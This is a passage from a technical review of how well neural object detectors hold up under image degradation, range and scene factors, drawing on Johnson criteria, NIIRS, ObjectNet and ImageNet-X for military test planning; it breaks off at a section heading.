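The lookup was better at strengths between the known ones. For new pairs, direct prediction was better on average, mostly because it made fewer large errors, although it was more accurate in only about half of the conditions. Two corruptions at once raised the error by 70% or more, but pairs new to the monitor were hardly more difficult than familiar ones. Errors stayed well under half those of the average guess. In an earlier round of the experiment, the curves for one condition measured on two different sets of photographs differed by only 0.015, so there is still much room for improvement.

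This is good evidence that a detector's average behaviour under combined degradations is orderly. It is weaker evidence for factor lists, because the monitor receives an image from the new condition, while a test planner has only the planned settings. The results do not show that performance in fog with sensor noise can be predicted from separate trials of fog and noise.

### Real scenes are a different test

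Low-dimensional behaviour under synthetic degradation does not imply low-dimensional behaviour in real scenes. The synthetic experiments use the same pool of photographs for every condition, so the effects of place, background and target largely average out of the curves. In the field, place, background and target change along with the weather.

Becker and colleagues also tested real driving images from BDD100K. They measured how far the detector's curves for vehicles shifted from those for clear days. Overcast, rainy and snowy days differed by 0.41 to 0.50 on their scale, barely more than chance variation, since two sets of images from the same condition could differ by up to 0.44. Night scenes differed by 1.8 to 2.4. Time of day was therefore a useful factor for this detector, but the daytime weather label was nearly useless. They did not test fog because the training set had only 130 foggy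 images.

They then trained new monitors on six combinations of scene type (city, highway or residential) and time of day. The error was 0.031 for vehicles, against 0.068 for guessing the average, and 0.036 for people, against 0.059. A monitor that used only image brightness did nearly as well, with errors of 0.037 for vehicles and 0.041 for people. When scene types were weighted by frequency, the two monitors were indistinguishable for vehicles. On the synthetic pairs, however, brightness was barely better than guessing the average, with an error of 0.206 against 0.211. The main direction of variation evidently differed between real driving and the synthetic images.

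Some of the real differences are also unrelated to image quality. On highways by day, 73% of the people in the training images were less than 32 pixels tall at the detector's input, compared with 57% in cities at night. For 46% of the city images taken at night, the monitor's prediction for people was closest to the curve for highways by day. Adjusting the threshold raised F1 by only about half a point.

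The results do not show that a monitor trained on synthetic corruptions works in real conditions, because Becker and colleagues trained these monitors on real images. The training images also came from the same collection as the test images, so the results do not show that the monitors work in new places. Becker and colleagues say their main limitation is the narrow range of synthetic degradations, and they suggest sampling different sensors and regions. A monitor trained only on fog, noise and blur has no examples of a truck that blends into the shed behind it on a clear day.

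## Johnson criteria, NIIRS and pixels on target applied to neural networks

The corruption experiments degrade a photograph but mostly leave the object in it the same size. In the field, a target also looks smaller as the range grows. Military engineers have long combined range, target size and camera into one number, the amount of detail visible across the target. If a neural detector's errors depended on that number as a human observer's do, testers could replace several factors with one. Several such scales exist, all based on experiments with people.

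### Johnson's line pairs

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, had observers look through image intensifiers at scale models of military vehicles and at charts of black and white bars. One black bar and one white bar make a line pair, or cycle. For each task, Johnson calculated how many cycles would fit across the vehicle's smaller dimension at the finest spacing the observers could make out.

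Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, list the numbers at which an observer has a 50% chance of success:

- 1.0 cycle for detection, which means seeing that something of military interest is there
- 1.4 cycles for orientation, which means seeing which way it points
- 4.0 cycles for recognition, which means telling a tank from a jeep
- 6.4 cycles for identification, which means telling one model of tank from another

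Each number has a tolerance of 20% to 25%. Johnson's colleagues did not expect anyone outside their own branch to use them.

A later formula extends the criteria to other probabilities. People often date it to 1958 as well, but Sjaardema and colleagues trace it to a 1974 paper by Lawson and Johnson:

P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7(N/N50)

N is the number of cycles visible across the target, and N50 is the number at which half the attempts succeed. E sets how steeply P rises with N, but does not change the 50% point at N50.

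Suppose a vehicle 2.3 metres high is 3 kilometres from a camera whose pixels each cover 0.1 milliradian. At that range a pixel spans 30 centimetres, so the vehicle is 7.7 pixels high. A cycle needs at least two pixels, one dark and one light, so N = 3.8. For recognition, N/N50 is 0.96, E is 3.37, and P is 46%. The table repeats the calculation at half and twice the range.

| Range | Pixels | Cycles | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
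|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 km | 15.3 | 7.7 | over 99% | 93% | 65% |
| 3 km | 7.7 | 3.8 | over 99% | 46% | 17% |
| 6 km | 3.8 | 1.9 | 93% | 10% | 3% |

These figures assume a sharp lens, clear air and strong contrast, so that only pixel size limits the observer. Doubling the range, halving the focal length and halving the height of the vehicle then all have the same effect, so the formula is a response surface with a single variable.

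### Where one number failed for people

Much of the history that Sjaardema and colleagues tell is about conditions that shift N50. In 1983 Schmieder and Weathersby found that observers needed 0.5 cycles to detect a target in an uncluttered scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one. The criteria failed for ships at some viewing angles, because the ratio between a ship's dimensions can vary from 1.2 to 14.6 as it turns. In a 1970 experiment, roughly 20% more observers found vehicles in foliage than on sand, a result most people would not expect.

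The Army therefore added factors to the formula. Its 2005 rule for detection with thermal cameras is

N50 = 0.75 × C × [(C/ΔT)² + 1]

where C is a clutter score from 1 (low) to 2.7 (high) and ΔT is the target's thermal contrast in kelvins. For a contrast of 3 kelvins, N50 is 0.83 in low clutter and 3.7 in high clutter. An observer in the cluttered scene would have to be 4.4 times closer for the same chance of success. This agrees with Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, a report from the Army's night vision laboratory, which puts the effect of clutter on range at up to a factor of four and says that very few features of a sensor matter as much.

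So a scale of visible detail works for people only if the scene stays similar or the tester adds a term for the scene. That term is a weak point for neural detectors. In the Army's models, analysts judged clutter by eye, so the term describes what confuses a person. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that a detector's misses depend on how often an object and a scene appear together in photographs, which no clutter score measures.

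### The targeting task performance metric

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs also objected to the way Johnson measured detail. His number depends only on the finest bars an observer can see. Two cameras may reach the same limit although one shows all the coarser detail with much better contrast, and the criteria would rate them equal. For the same reason, the criteria cannot predict the benefit of sharpening the edges in an image. The targeting task performance (TTP) metric adds up the contributions of coarse and fine detail:

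TTP = ∫ √(C / T(f)) df

Here f is the fineness of a pattern in cycles per milliradian, C is the target's contrast after the atmosphere has weakened it, and T(f) is the lowest contrast at which a person using that camera and display can see a pattern of fineness f. The integral covers the values of f where C is greater than T(f). Because of the square root, quadrupling the contrast at a given f only doubles the contribution to the integral there.

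To get a probability, analysts multiply TTP by the square root of the target's visible area and divide by the range. They use the result as N in a curve of the same form as Johnson's, with the constant V50 in place of N50 and a gentler exponent, E = 1.51 + 0.24(N/V50). Researchers determine V50 for each task and set of vehicles through experiments with trained observers.

T(f) includes the blur of the human eye, the noise in the visual system and the brightness of the display. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs set the constant for the effect of noise from an experiment in which three experienced, dark-adapted observers looked at bar charts through image intensifiers. A neural detector has no eye or display. It receives the sensor's values directly and can amplify a faint pattern until noise hides it. It must have some equivalent of T(f), but an engineer would have to measure it for each network, and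 further training could change it.

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs make clear that their model predicts the average probability of identification over ten to twenty observers and a set of similar vehicles, with an average error below 0.05. It does not predict the chance of identifying any individual vehicle, so it can support a claim about average performance but not about which images will fail.

They also say that the question "at what range can I identify a T-72 tank?" can't be answered without knowing which other vehicles might be present. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used T-72s, while Egypt, an American ally, owned Soviet T-62s, which look much like T-72s, and American M60s, which do not. The range at which a soldier could reliably identify a T-72 depended on which tank the Egyptians brought. In one experiment, observers identified vehicles at longer ranges after the testers removed three easily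 confused vehicles from a set of twelve. The same must be true of a network that chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a pixel threshold from a trial with four vehicle types won't hold for a detector that has to separate twelve.

### NIIRS and the image quality equation

Analysts of satellite and aerial photographs use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which dates from 1974. It runs from 0, for an image nobody can interpret, to 9, for one that shows objects at the scale of centimetres. The rating depends on which tasks an analyst could perform with the image. The smallest visible detail is 1.2 to 2.5 metres at level 4 and 0.4 to 0.75 metres at level 6, so it roughly halves with each level. Clark and Clark (2019) point out in *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error* that raters need special training and certification.

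Engineers designing a satellite have no images to rate, so they estimate the rating with the General Image Quality Equation (GIQE). Its fifth version is

NIIRS = A₀ + A₁ log₁₀ GSD + A₂ [1 − exp(A₃/SNR)] log₁₀ RER + A₄ (log₁₀ RER)⁴ + A₅/SNR

The equation has three variables. Ground sample distance (GSD) is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the signal with the random noise. Relative edge response (RER) measures how sharply brightness changes across an edge in the image. The six constants, A₀ to A₅, come from a fit to ratings by human analysts.

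### Satellite images for sensors that never flew

Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019), in *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether the best sensor according to this equation is also best for a network. They took 35,000 satellite images from a collection covering over 200 countries, with 1,000 images in each of 35 classes, such as race tracks, solar farms and swimming pools. Their software blurred and resampled each image and added noise to simulate a view from a small satellite 500 kilometres up.

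Jaffe and colleagues varied the focal length of a simulated camera from 0.1 to 1 metre. A longer focal length narrows the ground covered by each pixel, here from 30 metres to 3, but it also sends less light to each pixel, so the image becomes noisier. The best compromise lies between the extremes. For every setting, they retrained a large CNN on the altered images and tested it on unseen images. The network ranked other images by their similarity to a given one, and it scored well if images of the same class came first.

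The study compared lenses of different widths by their optical Q, which is the shortest wavelength of light times the focal length, divided by the product of the lens opening's width and the pixel spacing. Pixels are large and well lit at low Q and become finer and noisier as Q rises. The table gives the Q at which each measure peaked, averaged over four trials.

| Measure | Q at the peak | Value at the peak |
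|---|---|---|
| CNN retrained on the satellite images | 0.481 | 0.206 to 0.263 (ranking score) |
| Image quality equation | 0.840 | 0.9 to 1.5 (NIIRS) |
| CNN trained only on ImageNet | 0.834 | 0.045 to 0.046 (ranking score) |
| Structural similarity to the undegraded image | 0.549 | 0.714 to 0.775 |

For a given aperture, the retrained network did best when pixels were about 1.7 times as wide on the ground as the equation's optimum and the images had less noise. A designer who followed the equation would have designed for detail that did not help the network. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that designers chose the wrong optics for every satellite that was optimized with the equation and sends its images to a CNN.

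The network trained only on ImageNet photographs matched the equation almost exactly, but it hardly recognized anything. It scored 0.045, while ranking the images at random would score about 0.03 with 35 equally common classes. There is therefore little to support Jaffe and colleagues' suggestion that the network might work more like human vision.

The most encouraging result for a one-number scale is that the peak moved very little. Three of the four network designs did best at a focal length of 0.5 metres, and the fourth, the smallest, at 0.6. The curve was also nearly the same with a different training objective, and for a network trained on 20 classes and tested on the other 15. An equation fitted to machines instead of human analysts might therefore work for many networks.

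However, it would work only for averages over many classes. Swimming pools were easiest to recognize at a focal length of 0.3 metres and solar farms at 0.8, probably because the bright blue of a pool is still visible in coarse pixels while the grid of a solar farm is not. The curve was erratic with fewer than about 15 classes. A military detector with four or five types of vehicle could easily have a different best focal length.

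The gap between network and equation is also less certain than it appears in the table. The equation assumes a Q between 1 and 2, but Jaffe and colleagues mostly tested values below 1, outside its intended range. They did not ask any analysts to rate the images, and they acknowledge that human ratings might have been closer to the network's results. In their basic experiment, the stated lens opening of 5 centimetres and peak at a focal length of 0.5 metres give a Q of 0.75, much nearer the equation's optimum than 0.481. An opening of 7.5 centimetres would give 0.5, so one of the stated values may be wrong. In either case, the network peaked at a shorter focal length than the equation.

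Two other features of the study matter more for testing vehicle detectors. The pixels were at least 3 metres wide, so a truck would cover only a few of them, and the results therefore concern buildings and fields. Jaffe and colleagues also retrained the network for every setting, so their curve shows how much a network can learn from a sensor's images. A fielded detector keeps the same weights at every range and will probably lose more performance than the curve implies at sizes that were rare in its training images.

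### Quality scores taken from the image

A tester could instead skip the sensor's specifications and score the quality of each image as it arrives. Software for this exists, and most of it imitates the ratings that people give to pictures. The scores are called no-reference because they do not require an undamaged copy for comparison. (Structural similarity, which came closest to the retrained network in the table above, does require one, so it can help a designer but not an operator.)

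*A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) tests how well four no-reference image quality scores predict whether three networks correctly classify the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen correctly classified image above a randomly chosen misclassified one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

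The twelve combinations of score and network gave AUCs from 0.48 to 0.60. An operator who discarded the images with the worst scores would lose nearly as many good detections as bad ones. The scores were somewhat better at predicting average accuracy. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the strongest linear correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.47, which accounts for 22% of the variance, and several were close to zero. Object size varies little across most of the test images, so the experiment gives evidence about noise, blur and weather but very little about pixels on target.

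Drenkow and Unberath also show theoretically that once the image is known, the quality score carries no further information about whether the network is right. But this is true of any two calculations on the same image, and their results can still be correlated. Drenkow and Unberath recognize this, and say that score and accuracy will be related if both depend on the same features of the image. The measurements suggest that these scores and networks depend on few of the same features.

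They then built a new score that uses information about the classification task, and report that it predicts performance much better. This fits the result of Becker and colleagues, whose monitor used the detector's internal values to predict its average behaviour under many corruptions. Both succeeded by measuring image quality in terms of the machine's task.

### Pixel thresholds for machines

Engineers who work with detectors usually count pixels on target instead of cycles (for lidar, they count the laser points that land on an object). One set of rules for tank-sized targets, drawn from studies of algorithms, requires 50 to 70 pixels over the whole area of the target for detection, 150 for classification, 250 for recognition and 350 for identification. For human observers, the Army's 1990 ACQUIRE model revised Johnson's thresholds for these four tasks to 0.75, 1.5, 3 and 6 cycles, measured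 across the square root of the target's area. At two pixels per cycle, a threshold of N cycles equals (2N)² pixels on target.

| Task | Pixels for 50% success, people | Pixels for 94% success, people | Pixels, algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 9 | 50 to 70 |
| Classification | 9 | 36 | 150 |
| Recognition | 36 | 144 | 250 |
| Identification | 144 | 576 | 350 |

The 94% column uses Johnson's curve with N at twice N50. The rules for algorithms give "adequate" pixel counts without a stated success rate, so the last column could be compared with either of the others. With either column, identification takes people 64 times as many pixels as detection but takes algorithms only five to seven times as many, so no single correction factor could convert the human thresholds into machine ones.

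The difference at the top of the table is partly due to different meanings of "detection". Vollmerhausen and Jacobs explain that a human searcher spots something in a wide view, zooms in to check, and often finds that it is nothing. When the object is a target, the trial credits the wide view with the detection, even though that view also produced many false alarms. A detector that must decide from one image, with few false alarms, has a harder task at that stage.

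Work on performance curves for machines has begun, but there is little published data on how a detector's success falls with range. Some engineers have compared networks with the Army's models of human performance, for example at finding towers in infrared images for navigation. One curve can describe the average of a group of trained soldiers because that average is stable enough, but a network's performance depends heavily on its architecture and training. Nobody seems to have produced a machine version of V50 that testers generally accept.

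Irvine, Tanis and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by leaving out the network. They start with detailed signatures of each type of object, degrade them as a given sensor would, and estimate how much the types still overlap. From the overlap they calculate an approximate Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any method could achieve on such images. A buyer can use this to identify when a sensor cannot do the job with any software. But a real detector may have a much higher error rate, and the calculation does not show how much higher.

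Clark and Clark treat human error as roughly equal to the Bayes error, and therefore to the lowest error a trained model can reach. They planned to find the required resolution by showing people handwritten digits shrunk to between 1 and 28 pixels across. Their assumption is reasonable for clean pictures of familiar things but doubtful for degraded ones, since a network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one kind of noise outperformed people on that noise.

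More pixels still help a detector on average, as long as gaining the extra detail does not lose too much light. The factor list should therefore include pixels on target, as a measured quantity that replaces "short" and "long" range. An S-shaped curve is a sensible first guess for its effect. Testers should fit the curve to trials of the detector itself and refit it after each retraining.

They also need to count pixels at the network's input, because many systems first shrink each frame to a fixed size. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to 640, the vehicle at 3 kilometres goes from 7.7 pixels high to 2.6, with the same camera and range. Jaffe and colleagues found that cropping their images to the network's input size gave much higher scores than resizing them, while the curve of score against focal length kept nearly the same shape.

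Even a well-fitted curve gives every target of the same size the same detection probability, so it cannot show which of two same-sized trucks at 3 kilometres the detector will miss.

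## Image collections with controlled or labelled factors

Two trucks that cover the same number of pixels can differ in viewing angle, background and how much of them is hidden. Several research groups have built image collections that control or record such factors for every image, so anyone can measure how much each factor changes a network's accuracy. These collections are relevant to all three claims, but most of the tests use classifiers, not detectors.

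### Household objects in prescribed positions

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app told each worker which object to fetch, which room to use (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), which of three camera angles to take and which of 50 rotations to put the object in. The app showed no picture of the object, to avoid steering workers towards typical examples. It drew a box over the camera view with marked faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and the worker turned the object to match, usually to within about 20 degrees. They collected 95,824 pictures and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. The discarded pictures included photographs of screens, which many workers took when they didn't own the object.

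This is a better-designed experiment than most field trials. The app chose the settings at random, so no kind of object always appeared in its usual place, as a teapot does in photographs on the internet. Nearly 6,000 workers took part, so the pictures cover many different kitchens, and the result does not depend on one site as it would in a study of a single wood. Barbu and colleagues also removed pictures from places where many workers had used the same rooms. However, four rooms, three angles and 50 rotations make 600 combinations for each kind of object, and each kind has only about 160 pictures, so most combinations have none. The collection can still show the effect of a factor on average.

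Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2018, on the 113 object classes that both collections contain. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152 named the object correctly in 29% of the pictures. In a preliminary check, seven people who listed the objects they saw were right about 95% of the time.

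### How much each control explains

Barbu and colleagues report that ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings of each control by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These gaps add up to 50 points, so they are not shares of the 40 to 45 point drop, and the way the study calculated them makes them hard to interpret.

For each kind of object, the calculation ranked the settings from best to worst. It then averaged the scores at each rank over all objects. A kitchen might be the best background for a teapot and the worst for a hammer. The gap therefore combines the general effect of background, its interaction with the kind of object, and chance.

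Chance could account for a large part of these gaps. Each kind of object has about 164 pictures, or 41 per background. At an accuracy of 29%, a score based on 41 pictures has a standard error of about 7 points, and the best and worst of four such scores differ by about two standard errors on average. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap of nearly 15 points even if background had no effect. Some objects are much easier than others, which lowers the estimate to perhaps 12 or 13 points. The same calculation gives 9 or 10 points for viewpoint. For rotation, with about three pictures at each of 50 settings, chance would produce a gap far larger than 20 points, so the published figure must come from broader groups or from only part of the ranking.

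Barbu and colleagues also say that accuracy mostly returns to the ImageNet level if one keeps only the better-performing settings. This claim has the same weakness, because some settings picked after seeing the results will have done well by chance. Ranking the settings on half of the pictures and measuring accuracy on the other half would solve the problem. ObjectNet is strong evidence that networks trained on internet photographs did badly on pictures taken in ordinary homes, but without such a test it does not show how much of the loss each factor caused.

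Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet pictures and tested it on others. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures of each object, to 45% with 16, and only to 50% with 64. On eleven other collections, eight pictures per class had added about 37 points on average. A network can quickly adjust to a collection with its own uniform look, so the slow improvement suggests that the difficulty lies in the variety of positions and places. But retraining only the last layer doesn't change the features a network extracts from an image, and full retraining might have helped more.

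### Cropping to the object

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, whereas ObjectNet pictures often show a cluttered room. He drew a box around the named object in each of the 18,574 pictures in the shared classes and gave the classifiers only what was inside it. This recovered 10 to 15 points of the accuracy loss that Barbu and colleagues had reported. With his own code, the gain was 20 to 30 points, but his scores on the full pictures were lower than theirs. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Even if the largest gain applied to the original scores, at least 15 points of the loss would remain.

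Cropping removes the clutter and also enlarges the object, because the software resizes the crop to fill the network's input. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from having more pixels on the object, which a military tester would already record as range. Clutter probably matters too. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) reports a further gain from cutting the object out along its outline, which removes more background but should barely change the object's size.

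He also found pictures with wrong labels and some in which people could hardly recognize the object. Pictures that were hard for networks tended to be hard for people too, though he calls this part of the analysis somewhat anecdotal. If this pattern holds, a person could sometimes tell from an image that a network is likely to fail on it, even when the failure can't be predicted from any recorded factor.

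Borji's bounding boxes can also be used to test detectors. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) includes a version of ObjectNet for this purpose. Borji expected a large drop in performance for detectors too, reasoning that they find objects more easily than they name them.

### Newer networks

The 2019 gap has disappeared for the largest recent networks. The scores below come from *SigLIP 2* (2025), which introduces a family of networks trained on captioned pictures. Like the older CLIP, they classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes.

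| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 68.3% | 55.3% | −13.0 |
| CLIP, large size | 75.5% | 69.9% | −5.6 |
| SigLIP 2, smallest version | 74.0% | 66.1% | −7.9 |
| SigLIP 2, base size, 512-pixel input | 81.2% | 77.8% | −3.4 |
| SigLIP 2, large size, 512-pixel input | 83.5% | 84.6% | +1.1 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 85.0% | 88.0% | +3.0 |

A second family shows the same pattern. A development version of the network in *Perception Encoder* (2025) scored 83.7% on ImageNet and 87.5% on ObjectNet. Altering the training images more heavily, with random crops, brightness changes and mirror images, raised its ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points, but raised its average over six difficult test sets, including ObjectNet, by only 0.7 points.

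The comparison is looser than the one Barbu and colleagues made because the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, including many similar dog breeds, while ObjectNet scores usually cover only the 113 shared household classes. The ObjectNet images have been public since 2019. Each has a red border one pixel wide so that developers can search for copies in their training data, but with billions of training images it is hard to rule out that some copies were included.

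Still, these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement, so a 2019 result about which conditions make neural networks fail may not hold for today's large networks. It may still hold for small ones. The smallest SigLIP 2 loses almost eight points, and a drone with little computing power is more likely to carry a network of that size. Even the largest network, with an average of 88%, could still fail often at a particular rotation.

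### Sixteen labels for every ImageNet photograph

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) labels the 50,000 existing photographs in ImageNet's validation set. A trained annotator compared each image with three typical images of the same class and marked which of sixteen factors differed. These included pose, background, colour, texture, lighting, size in the frame, subcategory (a different breed or type, such as a minivan among cars), and whether another object or a person blocked the view. The three typical images were those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence, so the labels record differences from the images that were easiest for one network.

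Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the images, since two photographs hardly ever show an object in exactly the same position. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore chose one main factor for each image, the one whose name came closest in meaning to the annotator's written explanation. They then measured how each factor goes with mistakes:

error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

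By Bayes' rule, this also equals the factor's share among misclassified images divided by its share among all images. A ratio of 1 means that images with the factor are misclassified at the average rate, and a ratio of 2 means that they are misclassified at twice that rate.

One vision transformer, for example, had an overall accuracy of 84%, but it misclassified about a third of the images where the main difference was texture, subcategory or occlusion (something blocking the view). Its error rates on these images were 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall error rate. It did well on images where the main difference was pose, pattern, brighter lighting or a partial view.

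The results for pose in ImageNet-X and ObjectNet seem to conflict because the two collections measure different things. In ImageNet-X, "pose" means that the object's position differs from that in three other photographs, and nearly all of these positions are ordinary. If an annotator mainly noted that a dog faces left, the picture probably contained nothing more unusual. The low error ratio therefore does not show that a network would recognize a dog or a truck lying on its side.

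### Twice the errors, two percent of the variance

How well a factor with an error ratio of 2 predicts which images fail depends on how common the factor is. Suppose the factor is present in 10% of images and the network misclassifies 16% of all images. The error rate is then 32% with the factor and 14.2% without it. The variance between the two groups, calculated as for day and night, is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.32 − 0.142)², or about 0.0028. The total variance is 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.134, so the factor explains about 2% of the variance in errors.

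The factors with the highest ratios are much rarer than that. Texture is the main factor in only 283 of the 50,000 images.

| Factor | Share of images | Error ratio | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 10% | 2.0 | 2.1% |
| Texture | 0.6% | 2.1 | 0.1% |
| Texture, subcategory, or view blocked by an object or person | 2.0% | 2.1 | 0.5% |

The last row assumes a ratio of 2.1, about the highest in the example, for each of its factors. Even then, these images would contain only about 4% of the network's errors. Annotators ticked subcategory for 7% of images, so it would come closer to the assumed 10% if the analysis counted every tick, but the published ratios use only the main factor.

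### The same weaknesses in 2,200 networks

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined 2,200 networks, including CNNs and vision transformers, networks trained with and without labels, and networks trained with methods meant to make them more robust. All of these groups had similar error ratios. Overall accuracy predicted accuracy on images with each factor well, and networks improved on all factors as their training data grew. The robustness methods made no significant difference. Similarly, Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions reduced the average precision of several detectors by nearly the same amount.

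It is good evidence that the factors describe more than the quirks of one network, but the 2,200 networks are not independent confirmations because they were all tested on the same pictures. An object blocking the view was the main factor in only 80 of these pictures. Another 80 such pictures could easily give the transformer in the example an error rate anywhere from 22% to 42%, which corresponds to a ratio between 1.4 and 2.6. Testing more networks does not reduce this uncertainty. Most of the networks were also trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs, so they may share weaknesses that come from that collection.

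Some of the mistakes that the networks share are errors in ImageNet's labels. Other researchers have since relabelled the validation set more carefully. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the two sets of labels and found that the original ones were least accurate on the same factors that gave the best networks trouble. They suggest label errors as a possible explanation for the shared mistakes but don't test it. The effect may be considerable. The largest version of *SigLIP 2* scores 85.0% against the original labels and 88.5% against the new ones, so nearly a quarter of its apparent errors disappear, though the new labels also accept several answers for a picture with several objects. A field trial can avoid this problem if the testers placed the vehicles themselves. The problem remains when analysts label a test set from the images alone, and they are most likely to mislabel vehicles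 that are half hidden or of an unusual type.

### Rendered objects at random angles

A computer can set the viewing angle of a 3D model exactly, which a human photographer cannot do with a real object. In *Objaverse*, Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022) collected more than 800,000 3D models and sorted about 47,000 of them into 1,156 categories. They rendered each categorized model from 12 random orientations on a plain background and tested how often seven CLIP-style networks named the object correctly. The networks were right on 21% to 33% of the images, but they named 44% to 52% of the objects correctly from at least one of the 12 orientations. Deitke and colleagues concluded that performance drops dramatically at unusual angles.

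The second measure stands in for the view a photographer would normally choose, but it is a best-of-twelve score. Even a network that guessed at random would score higher on it than on the first, so the difference of 18 to 23 points does not measure the effect of an unusual angle alone. Rendering a normal front view of each object would have given a fairer comparison.

The two measures together limit how much orientation can explain. The largest network was right on 32.3% of the images and named 50.1% of the objects at least once. If its successes were independent from view to view, it would have named 99% of the objects at least once. It failed on half of the objects from every angle and was right on about 64% of the views of the other half. At least 48% of the variance in its results therefore lies between objects, so orientation can explain at most 52%. For all seven networks, at least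 a third of the variance lies between objects. Part of the variance between objects will come from odd object models and unclear category names, since artists uploaded most of the objects to a website for their own purposes.

An upper limit of 52% is still far more than any label in ImageNet-X could explain. A renderer can produce extreme levels of a factor as often as needed, whereas ImageNet contains few photographs taken from strange angles. However, the best orientation probably differs between objects, so a "rotation" factor with the same levels for every object would explain less than 52%.

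Rendering also introduces its own differences. The larger CLIP network in the SigLIP 2 table correctly classifies 75.5% of ImageNet photographs but only 29.1% of these images. The categories, the angle and the artificial look all differ between the two sets, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the angle.

### Comparison with an operational factor list

Military testers can compare the sixteen labels in ImageNet-X with their own list of operational factors. The table shows the closest label for each factor, followed by four labels that match no factor. The last column is based on the groups on which Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report that most networks do poorly or well.

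| Operational factor | Closest label | Images with it as main factor | Most networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Background | 14,743 | Do well |
| Range | Object smaller in the frame | 1,449 | In neither group |
| Time of day | Darker lighting | 123 | Do well |
| Target type | Subcategory | 586 | Struggle |
| Weather | None | | |
| None | Shape | 675 | Struggle |
| None | Texture | 283 | Struggle |
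| None | Blocked by another object | 80 | Struggle |
| None | Several prominent objects | 41 | Struggle |

Different networks fail on the same kinds of image, and ordinary people with a checklist could name those kinds, which supports using a short list of factors. But most of the informative labels are not on the operational list. Range and darkness, which are on it, can't explain many errors in these photographs because they hardly vary there, so this is weak evidence that they don't matter. Only 123 of the 50,000 photographs had darkness as their main factor, and people who put pictures on the internet seldom photograph a truck from 3 kilometres away. In the driving images that Becker and colleagues used, where night is common, darkness changed the detector's behaviour far more than daytime weather did.

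The study's evidence on darkness is inconsistent. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues list darkness among the factors that most networks handle well, but in their closer analysis of the vision transformer and a ResNet-50, they list it among the weaknesses of both. For the transformer, darkness more than doubled the error rate on snakes and on a group made up of clothing and home appliances. Each of these figures must rest on a handful of pictures, since there were 123 dark images spread over 1,000 classes.

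The sceptic has a stronger case on texture and occlusion, because the usual test plan records neither. Texture also mattered in the cue-suppression experiments. Target type is usually recorded, but in coarser form. The label "truck" combines variants that the network may treat very differently, whereas ImageNet-X separates a minivan from other cars. Testers could record each vehicle's variant, its surface and how much of it is hidden with little extra effort. This would improve their estimates of average performance, although, judging by the ImageNet-X figures, it would identify only a small part of the individual misses.

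Testers would have to repeat the analysis after each round of training. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 many times, changing only how strongly they altered the training images. Random colour changes made the network better with unusual colours and dark images but worse with changes of pose. Blurring helped with texture and subcategory but also made the network worse with pose. A contractor who retrains a detector to handle dusk could similarly make it worse at recognizing vehicles from the side, and a tester who repeated only the dusk trials would not find out.

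## Regression models of neural detection errors

ImageNet-X measures how much each label by itself raises the error rate. A tester who has recorded several factors for every image can instead fit one equation to all the hits and misses, then check how many misses it accounts for.

The equation for the invented drone test added and subtracted percentages, which can produce impossible results. Without its interaction term, it would predict that the detector finds 101% of vehicles at short range, by day, on open ground. Logistic regression avoids this by working with odds, the chance of detection divided by the chance of a miss. A detection rate of 80% means odds of 4. The equation is

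log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of detection, the x's are the factors, and the β's are coefficients fitted to make the observed hits and misses most probable. p stays between 0 and 1 however large the right-hand side becomes. With a coefficient of 0.7, raising the factor by one unit doubles the odds of detection, which takes p from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%.

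The choice of scale affects which interactions appear. In the drone test, terrain did not interact with range or time of day on the percentage scale. But woodland divided the odds of detection by 2.7 at short range by day and by only 1.3 at long range at night, so a logistic equation would need interaction terms for terrain. Gilmore's principle that a few low-order terms dominate may hold on one scale but not another.

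### How testers judge lack of fit

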